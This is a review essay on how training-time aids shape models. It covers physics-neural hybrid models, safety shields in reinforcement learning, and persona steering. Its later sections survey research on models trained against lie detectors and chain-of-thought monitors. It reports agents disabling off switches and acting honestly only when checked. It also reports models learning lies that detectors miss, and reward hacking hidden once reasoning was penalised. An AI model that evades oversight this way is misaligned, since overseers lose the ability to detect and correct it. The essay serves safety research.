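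The general problem, described in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026), is that the lowest achievable loss can be about the same for every value of the scientific parameter. The data alone then cannot identify the right value, although they could if the equation were complete and had no network beside it. This matters because scientists often build such models to find that value.

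### The smallest correction that fits

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, resolve the tie by preferring the smallest neural correction. Their method, APHYNITY, writes the rate of change of a system's state X as the sum of a physical part $F_p$ and a neural part $F_a$, and solves

$$\min_{F_p,\,F_a} \|F_a\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dX_t}{dt} = F_p(X_t) + F_a(X_t)$$

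for all the observed data. The size of the correction, $\|F_a\|$, is based on its average square over the data. In practice, the method minimises this size plus a weighted forecasting error, and raises the weight during training for as long as errors remain.

The solution is unique if the possible versions of the physical equation form a Chebyshev set, meaning that every point in the surrounding space has exactly one nearest point in the set. A circle in a plane is not a Chebyshev set, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Under the measure of size that APHYNITY uses, every closed convex set is a Chebyshev set, including all the families of equations in the experiments.

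In one experiment, researchers simulated two chemicals that spread and react with each other, but supplied an equation for the spreading alone. Fitting only this equation gave an average error of 67.6% in the rates of spreading. Adding a neural network and training both parts only to forecast well reduced the error to 6.39%, and APHYNITY reduced it to 2.33%. So training only to forecast well did not make the model bypass the equation completely in this case. When the researchers supplied the full equation, APHYNITY shrank the neural correction to almost nothing.

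### Comparing the model with its physics-only version

The size of a correction is easy to define when the network's output is added to the equation's, but less clear when the network transforms the equation's output, for example by turning a pendulum's angle into an image. *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2021) uses a more general penalty. A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the example from them. In the paper's version, some of these numbers are physical parameters, such as a pendulum's natural frequency, and the reconstruction uses a physics equation together with neural networks.

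They add two kinds of regulariser, or extra loss term. One penalises differences between the full model and a version in which simple fixed or linear functions replace the neural parts. This resembles Debot and Marra's penalty, which compares a model with and without its side path. The other kind uses the equation to generate artificial examples from parameters the researchers choose, then trains the model to recover those parameters. Another neural stage learns to convert real data into data that resembles the equation's output, so that what the model learns from the artificial examples carries over to real ones.

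The experiment used simulated pendulums with friction and a changing external force. Without the regularisers, the average error was 0.370 in the reconstruction and 1.04 in the frequency. With them, the errors were 0.363 and 0.229. The reconstructions were about equally good, so comparing them would not reveal that one model had the frequency badly wrong. Most of the improvement in frequency came from the penalty that compares the model with its physics-only version, since leaving out just that penalty gave a frequency error of 0.889.

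### When the smallest correction is wrong

A unique solution may still be the wrong one. In the pendulum example, the network's part is (k − 4) sin θ − 0.2v. Its average square is smallest when

$$k = 4 + 0.2\,\frac{\text{average of } v\sin\theta}{\text{average of } \sin^2\theta}$$

This gives the true value, 4, only if v sin θ averages to zero. Over many swings, the average is close to zero because the pendulum passes through most angles in both directions. But if the missing force resembles the known one, choosing the smallest correction makes the equation account for part of the missing force.

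That probably explains one of Takeishi's results. The system was an oscillator with one force proportional to its position x and another proportional to x³, and the supplied equation included only the first. Since x and x³ always have the same sign, giving the first force the wrong strength can account for part of the second. Penalising the size of the correction gave an error of 0.187 in the strength of the first force, compared with 0.013 for Takeishi's own method.

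This method assumes that a network must learn a finely tuned correction when the supplied equation is wrong, and has a simpler task when the equation is right. At each step, training shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. The method needs no penalty designed for a particular combination of network and equation.

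On real wind-tunnel measurements, the method reduced the error in a physical parameter from 0.696 to 0.019, while the prediction error changed only from 53.1 to 50.9. The true parameter was unknown, so Takeishi compared the estimates with a published reference value. On the simple pendulum, the penalty on size gave a more accurate estimate of the frequency but much worse predictions. Takeishi acknowledges that no method of this kind can guarantee the correct parameter without further assumptions about the data.

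### Two branches that cancel each other

Hassaballa and Lazar (2026), in *PE-MHL*, observed in practice a failure that corresponds to the pendulum model with k = 9. They fitted a curve to noisy data points by adding the outputs of a neural network and a cubic polynomial, which stood in for a physics equation. When they trained both branches only to reduce the total error, the sum fitted the data well, but the branches became near mirror images that largely cancelled, and neither looked like a meaningful part of the curve.

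The prediction depends causally on the polynomial, but much of what the polynomial contributes is an error that the network has learned to undo. Ablation alone could therefore be misleading. Removing the polynomial would leave the network's large opposing output in place and ruin the prediction, which would make the polynomial seem essential.

Hassaballa and Lazar's remedy is to fit the polynomial alone first, then penalise later changes to its coefficients:

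$$L = \text{average squared error} + \lambda\,\|\theta_{\text{poly}} - \theta_{\text{first fit}}\|^2$$

With this penalty, the polynomial kept its overall shape and the network learned mainly what the polynomial did not fit. This comparison uses only two plots for one simple curve, so it shows that branches can cancel each other out but not how often they do.

Staying close to the first fit also preserves any mistakes in it. When Yin and colleagues fitted their incomplete chemical equation alone, its parameters were wrong by 67.6% on average. A strong penalty on moving away from that fit would have kept the parameters near those values and left the network to compensate.

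Designers can avoid competing branches by using a single network. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, penalise a network if its average response to certain inputs differs from a known function. The model contains no separate equation that the network could bypass or cancel. But the constraint applies only to the average, so a network could satisfy it by doubling the correct effect in half the cases and producing no effect in the rest.

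## Filters and steering signals removed after training

The hybrid models in the previous section keep both the equation and the network after training. Designers remove some other parts once training ends. For example, a safety filter may guard a robot while it learns, and a steering signal may alter a language model's activations during fine-tuning. A robot that depends on its safety filter becomes dangerous once the filter is gone, but designers who use a steering signal may want the model to change when the signal is removed.

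### How an agent learns behind a filter

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that can be negative. The agent's policy determines how likely it is to choose each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single game.

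*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two ways for a safety filter to intervene. A pre-shield limits the agent to a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action after the agent has chosen it and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Both rely on a risk calculated for every action, which is the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. With a threshold of 5%, the filter allows an action with a risk of 2% and blocks one with a risk of 8%.

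Suppose a robot at the top of a staircase can go forward, which means falling and a reward of −100, or turn aside, which costs 1 point. It keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each action. Both estimates start at 0, and after each attempt the robot moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward r it received:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big)$$

where α is the learning rate. The table shows where the estimates end up.

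| Training | Estimate for going forward | Estimate for turning | Choice once there is no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −100 | −1 | Turns |
| Pre-shield removes "forward" from the list | 0 | −1 | Goes forward |
| Post-shield turns the robot, which records the result under "forward" | −1 | −1 | Either |

Neither filter lets the robot learn that going forward loses 100 points. With the pre-shield, the robot even rates the dangerous action above the safe one, because it has never tried the dangerous action and its estimate for that action is still 0. In a neural network, that estimate would shift as the network learned about other actions, but it still wouldn't reflect the fall.

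### Switching a filter off or fading it out

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a filter is removed partway through training. The experiments used six small grid worlds in which the agent has incomplete information. In one, the agent has to leave a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. It gains 1,000 points for reaching the exit, loses 1,000 for hitting a trap and loses 1 for each move.

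The filter keeps track of every state the agent could be in. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid all hazards and reach its goal afterward, whatever it observes next. Building the filter required knowing which moves were possible in each world, but not how probable they were.

The agents learned with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes the actions taken in high-reward episodes more likely. They trained for 5,000 episodes, each with at most one safety violation. The table gives the average number of violations across the six worlds.

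| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The counts during learning make the agents that started with a filter look better than they were, because they could not commit any violations in the first 1,000 episodes. The 1,867 violations after the sudden switch-off come from at most 4,000 episodes, a rate of about 47%, compared with 63% for the agents that never had a filter. The counts after learning are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the fading schedule did far better than either the sudden switch-off or no filter.

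Under this schedule, the filter is always active for the first 1,000 episodes. After that, it applies with probability p, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. When p is 0.95, about 5 in every 100 forbidden actions go through, whereas all 100 would go through after a sudden switch-off. The agent receives penalties for the few that go through and can learn from them before the filter weakens further.

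Those agents also received penalties and had up to 4,000 episodes to learn from them, yet they still committed 502 violations afterwards. So the agents that went through the fade seem to have benefited from the gradual change as well as from the penalties. A likely reason is that most episodes during the fade still ended well, so the agent kept being rewarded for a route that worked while it learned what to avoid near it.

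The filter also helped the agents find such a route. In the maze, an agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps without the filter, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. This probably explains why agents trained with the filter committed fewer violations than agents trained without one, even when the filter was switched off suddenly.

### When the filter stays until training ends

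Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite order in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash.

Before each crossing, the filter calculated the lowest collision risk the agent could achieve over the next 15 steps after each possible turn. The strict version blocked turns with a risk above 1%, and the lenient version blocked those above 50%. Könighofer and colleagues suspected that an ordinary filter would keep the agent from learning which turns were dangerous, so they also deducted 100 points from some agents for every blocked turn, whether or not the agent would have chosen it.

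The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. One set of agents had rewards that encouraged them to cut off the opponent, a risky tactic. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without a filter | Wins with the strict filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 | 43 |
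| Strict filter | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict filter, with penalties for blocked turns | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Lenient filter, with penalties for blocked turns | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the filter in place, all the agents played about equally well. Without it, wins fell three to five times as much for the agents trained with a filter as for the one trained without. Reward during training did not reveal this problem, since every filtered agent earned more than the unfiltered one. In tests at regular intervals during training, the filtered agents also caused more collisions whenever they played without the filter.

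The penalties helped, but not enough. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties confused the agent by punishing a turn that might lead to a collision several steps later, whereas an unfiltered agent loses points when the collision occurs. The penalty may also be too large. An unfiltered agent loses 100 points when it loses a game, so a turn with a 2% risk of a collision lowers its score by about 2 points on average. The strict filter deducts the full 100 points for that turn, the same as for a certain crash. Filtered agents also rarely see the positions that follow a dangerous turn, so they get little practice at escaping from them.

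The main difference between the two studies is that Carr and colleagues kept training their agents after they began removing the filter, while Könighofer and colleagues tested their snakes without further training. The snake results therefore measure how much the policies depended on the filter at the moment of removal, and those of Carr and colleagues measure how well agents can recover from that dependence.

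The unfiltered agents also differed in how well they learned. The snake trained without a filter won 87% of its games, but unfiltered agents in the grid worlds often learned badly. In one world, they settled in a corner out of reach of the patrolling robots and averaged −100 points, while the best possible policy would have earned 991. A filter can help more when an agent would otherwise learn little. The obvious way to test how much each difference matters would be to fade out the filter in the snake game, which nobody has done yet.

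*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers can discard a filter once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Judging by the snake results, this is risky if the policy is optimal only with the filter in place.

### Teaching the policy as well as correcting it

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) designed a method for training robots that will run without a filter after training. They warn that a policy trained with only a filter may never internalise the safety constraint, so they also reward the policy for proposing safe actions.

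Their filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For example, h can be the distance to an obstacle. The filter changes the robot's proposed velocity as little as possible while ensuring that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

With α equal to 1 per second, a robot may approach the obstacle at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but at only half a metre per second when it is half a metre away. The robot carries out the corrected action, but the additional reward depends on the action the policy proposed. The policy therefore loses reward when it relies on the filter to prevent an accident.

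A humanoid robot trained this way in simulation then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world with no filter running. The snake agents also received penalties for unsafe actions, but for collisions that might happen many steps later. The barrier function concerns the robot's motion at that moment, so it should be easier to learn from if Könighofer and colleagues are right about why their penalties failed.

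### Learning rules and overridden actions

Whether an agent adapts to a filter also depends on how it learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning rules in cases where the action carried out can differ from the one the policy chose.

Suppose a robot at a junction can turn right and collect 4 points, or turn left and come to a gate. Driving through the gate earns 10 points and stopping there earns 0. When the robot tries to drive through, a supervisor stops it nine times out of ten. The robot sees which action it actually carried out, so when it is stopped, it records the 0 under "stop", not "drive through". It correctly learns that driving through is worth 10. The rules differ in how they use this to value the left turn.

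| Learning rule | What it assumes will happen at the gate | Value of turning left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | 10 | Left |
| Virtual Sarsa | The action the policy would choose | 10 | Left |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action actually carried out | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Right |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing, since it compares the total rewards of whole policies | 1 | Right |

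Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the supervisor. They average 1 point when they could have had 4, but they would choose well if the supervisor were removed. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies adapt to the supervisor and earn more while it is present.

An agent can also adapt by removing its supervisor. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could disable an off switch that might otherwise interrupt it. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch, while those trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. In another experiment, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because these learning rules ignored this change to the agents' actions as well.

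In a third experiment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality, while doing the task honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, which had no supervisor. Evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, so the check never stopped it. Langlois and Everitt argue that the learning rules that earned the least may be the best choice here, because they make the flaw obvious.

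The snake agents became dependent on their filter even though they used a form of Q-learning. The proof that Q-learning ignores overrides requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. If the supervisor stopped the robot at the gate every time, the robot would never learn that driving through earns 10 points. A filter that always blocks dangerous actions breaks the same condition. The proof also assumes a table with a separate value for each state and action, not a neural network. A fading filter would help to meet the first condition because it occasionally lets every action through, but the agents of Carr and colleagues used REINFORCE, which was not among the four rules.

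### Keeping the filter for good

If the filter never goes away, dependence on it may do no harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent can train behind a filter and still perform as well in the long run as the best policy that never violates safety. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The filter is perfect. It blocks every action that would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever, and leaves every other action unchanged.
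- Every training episode starts within that set.
- The filter, the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The learning algorithm is one that converges on ordinary problems of this kind.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s, with later rewards counting for less. If the policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered world, then the policy and filter together satisfy

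$$V_{\text{policy + filter}}(s) \ge V_{\text{best safe policy}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action, so the agent cannot do better than the best safe policy. It also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent can match that policy. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both worlds.

The theorem does not guarantee safety if the filter is removed. If a post-shield always turns the robot aside at the top of the stairs, a policy that always goes forward there and a policy that always turns aside are both optimal, but only the second is safe without the shield.

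The accompanying experiments used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track without hitting anything. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. Over five runs per task, agents with this filter had no violations and earned at least as much reward as agents trained by other methods. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety let some violations through, though fewer than the other methods.

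*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to games between two robots and also tests the effect of adding a filter after training. Four-legged robots competed to reach each other's end of a field, and a robot lost if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained with the filter won 76.5% of their simulated games. Adding the filter to policies trained without one made them safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, and all of them stayed far below 76.5%.

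In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter lowered the win rates of three of the four kinds of policy. One win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0% with no gain in safety. These policies often proposed unsafe actions, and the filter's corrections disrupted their play. Adding a filter after training can therefore create a mismatch with the policy, just as removing one can.

### Supplying an unwanted trait during training

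Preventative steering, introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), deliberately uses the loss of a behavior when the signal producing it is removed. Fine-tuning data may teach a language model an unwanted trait, such as flattery or malice, along with something useful. During fine-tuning, the designer adds a steering signal that produces the trait, so that training changes the weights less toward it, and then removes the signal.

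To find the trait's direction in the model's activations, researchers average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. The result is called a persona vector. During fine-tuning, they add it to the residual stream after one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \varepsilon v$$

where v is the persona vector and ε is the strength of the steering. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes this as a constant "dose" of the trait, which relieves the pressure on the weights to move in that direction.

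The two-route network from earlier in the report illustrates this if one route is fixed. Suppose a trait strength of 6 fits the data best, steering contributes d, and the learned weights contribute b. With the loss ½(6 − d − b)², training ends at b = 6 − d, so the trait has strength 6 − d after steering is removed.

| Supplied during training, d | Learned by the weights, b | Trait after removal |
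|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −3 | −3 |

In the last row, the steering supplies too much of the trait, so the weights learn to suppress it. They continue to suppress it after the steering stops, when there is no longer any excess to offset.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They fine-tuned it on malicious answers to ordinary questions, then had another model score its responses for malice from 0 to 100. On strongly malicious data, the score was 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, it was 34.3 without steering and 1.3 with it. On the strongly malicious data, the score fell as steering increased, from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 2.8 at a strength of 9.

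Grant and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to be malicious whenever its activations contained something unusual. They added a random vector of the same size, and the model kept 98% of its malice after they removed it, so the direction of the vector matters.

Several measurements suggest that the steering works partly by supplying too much of the trait, as in the last row of the table. The loss on the malicious data was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75. At a strength of 2, it was higher than with no steering, and the gradient pushed the activations away from malice. Once the steering was removed after training, the model's activations along the malicious direction were lower than the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had raised them. Steering could also reduce malice that a model already had. When Grant and colleagues continued training a malicious model on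 malicious data, its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without.

The simple calculation is only part of the explanation. Removing the part of the gradient that lies along the malicious direction made steering less effective, but steering still worked. In these shorter runs, the removal raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, compared with about 90 without steering. The method works much better for some traits and models than for others. It lowered the same Qwen model's score for making things up only from 99.3 to 86.0, and a steered Llama 3.1 8B still scored 55.8 for malice.

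### What else the steering changes

Designers want the model to learn everything in the data except the unwanted trait. Grant and colleagues tested this with malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. Without steering, the model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. At a steering strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, while malice fell from 91.9 to 37.5. Strengths of 3 or more prevented nearly all the malice but also blocked the capitals. Capital letters have nothing to do with malice, so steering can evidently interfere with learning other traits that the designer wants the model to have.

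In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering affected models' refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught them either to flatter users or to make things up, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across these strengths, so a designer who checked only general ability would have seen no problem.

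The table shows the results for the tendency to make things up. The last two columns give the share of requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of requests for dangerous help.

| Model | Trait score after steering at strength 3 | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
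| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering changed refusals far more than it changed making things up, the trait it was meant to prevent. Most of the change in refusals appeared at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still scored above 96% on that trait.

The side effect was useful here but less favourable when the trait was flattery. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests after steering rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell on another test. On the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests on that other test rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

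The fine-tuning data may explain the large improvement in refusals. Without steering, the same three models let through only 8%, 20% and 48% of the HarmBench requests after training on flattery, far fewer than after training to make things up. The fabrication data had apparently weakened their refusals, and steering may have prevented much of that damage while leaving most of the intended trait in place.

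## Models trained against lie detectors and reasoning monitors

Safety filters and steering signals directly change what a model does during training. A filter, for example, blocks an unsafe action regardless of what the policy has learned. A detector used in the training signal scores the model for an unwanted property such as lying, and training rewards low scores, so the detector affects behaviour only through what the model learns from those scores.

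### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose an answer earns a task reward r, a detector gives it a score s, and training maximises

$$R = r - \lambda s$$

where λ sets how much the score counts. If lying earns a higher r, the model can lower s by telling the truth or by telling lies that the detector misses. The detector's score cannot show which of these happened, just as the loss in the two-weight network could not show which route the network used. An experimenter has to check the answers against the facts.

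A model could lower a perfect detector's score only by being honest. Training against an imperfect detector is more likely to produce an honest model if the detector misses few lies, because the model is then seldom rewarded for lying. Honesty is also more likely if lying earns little more reward than telling the truth, and if training keeps the model close to an honest starting point.

### A lie detector in the labelling step

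Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested these conditions with DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background information. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

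The experiment imitates a company that cannot afford to check every answer carefully. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy estimates that thoroughly checking one long coding session could cost thousands of dollars. The company therefore has a few expensive labellers who recognise lies and many cheap ones who don't. The cheap labellers prefer the lies because a model that lies can promise more than it can deliver.

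The company uses a detector to divide the work:

- The expensive labellers check 5% of the examples, and the company trains a detector on the results. The detector reads activations from a middle layer of the language model.
- The detector scores the remaining examples. Answers that it flags go to the expensive labellers, and all others go to the cheap ones.
- The company trains the model on the labellers' preferences.

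The detector is used only when the examples are labelled, and the model never receives the detector's score directly. The model is still trained against the detector, because the labels favour lies that the detector misses. A company would create the same incentive by giving its labellers a lie detector.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with a formula. A truthful answer is worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The probability that a labeller prefers the lie is

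$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

This gives 73% for an undetected lie. The paper puts the figure for a detected lie at 5%, although the formula gives 12%.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with two methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from the labelled pairs without generating its own answers.

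| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A model that had learned only that lying earns more reward could not have produced the 93%. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29 points on average, while the truth earns 1. Lying earns more than telling the truth only if the model favours lies the detector misses, and nearly all of this model's answers scored below the detector's threshold.

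### The three factors that decided the outcome

The share of lies the detector caught mattered most with GRPO. When that share was below about 70% to 75%, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, and the change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive was abrupt.

The second factor was how much the model could explore. DPO models lied gradually more as the detector got worse, but their lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. When the detector caught 82% of lies, a model that lied as often as the labels favoured lies would lie in roughly a fifth of its answers, close to the 15% in the table. So the DPO models seem to have learned the labellers' average preference without learning which lies would succeed.

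The third factor was a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO maximises

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the trained model's answer probabilities π differ from the starting model's, $\pi_0$. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and the lies approached zero as β rose. When it caught about 90%, β made much less difference, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

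A standard result about this objective explains why a small change in β can matter so much. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, up to a constant. Since an undetected lie is worth 1 point more than the truth, the odds of an undetected lie against a truthful answer become

$$\frac{\pi(\text{undetected lie})}{\pi(\text{truth})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{undetected lie})}{\pi_0(\text{truth})}\; e^{1/\beta}$$

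The table applies this to a model that starts with one undetected lie for every million truthful answers.

| β | Undetected lies under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

Training may never reach that policy. At the starting rate, a model that writes 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of producing one undetected lie for training to reward. Exploration therefore matters as well as β. In the experiment, such lies were far more common at the start because the model had first learned to imitate the answers that labellers preferred, some of which were lies.

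A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point during training, does not always help. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* replicated earlier research on reward hacking using open models. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making software tests pass without writing working code. Models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may do more to preserve how a model's reasoning reads than how the model behaves.

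Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a lie detector only if it catches more than 90% of lies, preferably with a method like DPO and a strong KL penalty, and with a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. Their results come from one dataset and from models of up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. They also scored every answer using the original model's activations, so they did not test what happens when training can change the activations the detector reads.

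The researchers found no clear trend with model size, and it is hard to predict what larger models would do. Detectors that read activations tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models learn from fewer examples, so they could learn from the rare lies that a good detector misses. When the researchers used a more accurate reward model with GRPO, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate.

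### Penalties that reached written reasoning by accident

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have another model check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning as well as to the answers. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise its models' reasoning.

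Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose as much as those features did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and those it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who watched only the wording would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

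In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The result also fits the objective at the start of this section, since hacking still earned a reward and the model could reduce the penalty just by writing less about hacking.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

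It is less clear that these errors changed the models. The affected episodes involved computer use, office tasks and some science and engineering problems. One reader of the post argued that the reasoning would make no difference in these episodes because only the finished task would count toward the reward. Another replied that a model grading the work would naturally mark it down if the reasoning included an explicit intention to cheat. The error was much rarer in the later Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, yet tests found no significant change in how well monitors could follow the model or in how often it acted covertly. This is some evidence against a large effect, although the two models may differ in other ways.

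The post suggests that developers test for such exposure by taking random training episodes, changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. This is a swap test on the reward calculation instead of the network. The post estimates that a reliable checking process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

### Lies the detector has not seen

The detector in the DolusChat experiment worked on the same kind of lies it had trained on. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on other kinds of lies, which language models had produced under pressure rather than researchers had written. A model first answered a question in a neutral setting, which showed what it believed, and then answered again when it had a reason to say something else. In one setting, a chess program had orders to keep its rating low or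 face deletion. In another, the model worked in public relations for a company with a scandal. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples across 12 settings.

The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied, training them on half of the types of lie and testing them on the other half. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random truthful statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data. On the other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model.

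An AUROC of 0.75 falls far short of what Cundy and Gleave recommend. If the scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at that level must flag about 63% of truthful answers to catch 90% of lies. With an AUROC of 0.95, it would flag about 15%. The detector in the DolusChat experiment caught about 90% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers.

The detectors seemed to learn the surface features of each situation. One that had trained on models denying they could draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both claim a lack of ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest several reasons:

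- A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so it cannot learn to report that cause.
- Some of the labelled lies may be automatic responses to a cue rather than attempts to mislead.
- A role may change what the model believes for the moment, in which case the label "lie" is wrong.

The labels were certainly uncertain. When GPT-5 checked them with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

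Large models did much better without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Models generally detected lies better when asked about another AI than when asked about themselves. Some lies were easy to spot because the transcript included instructions to lie.

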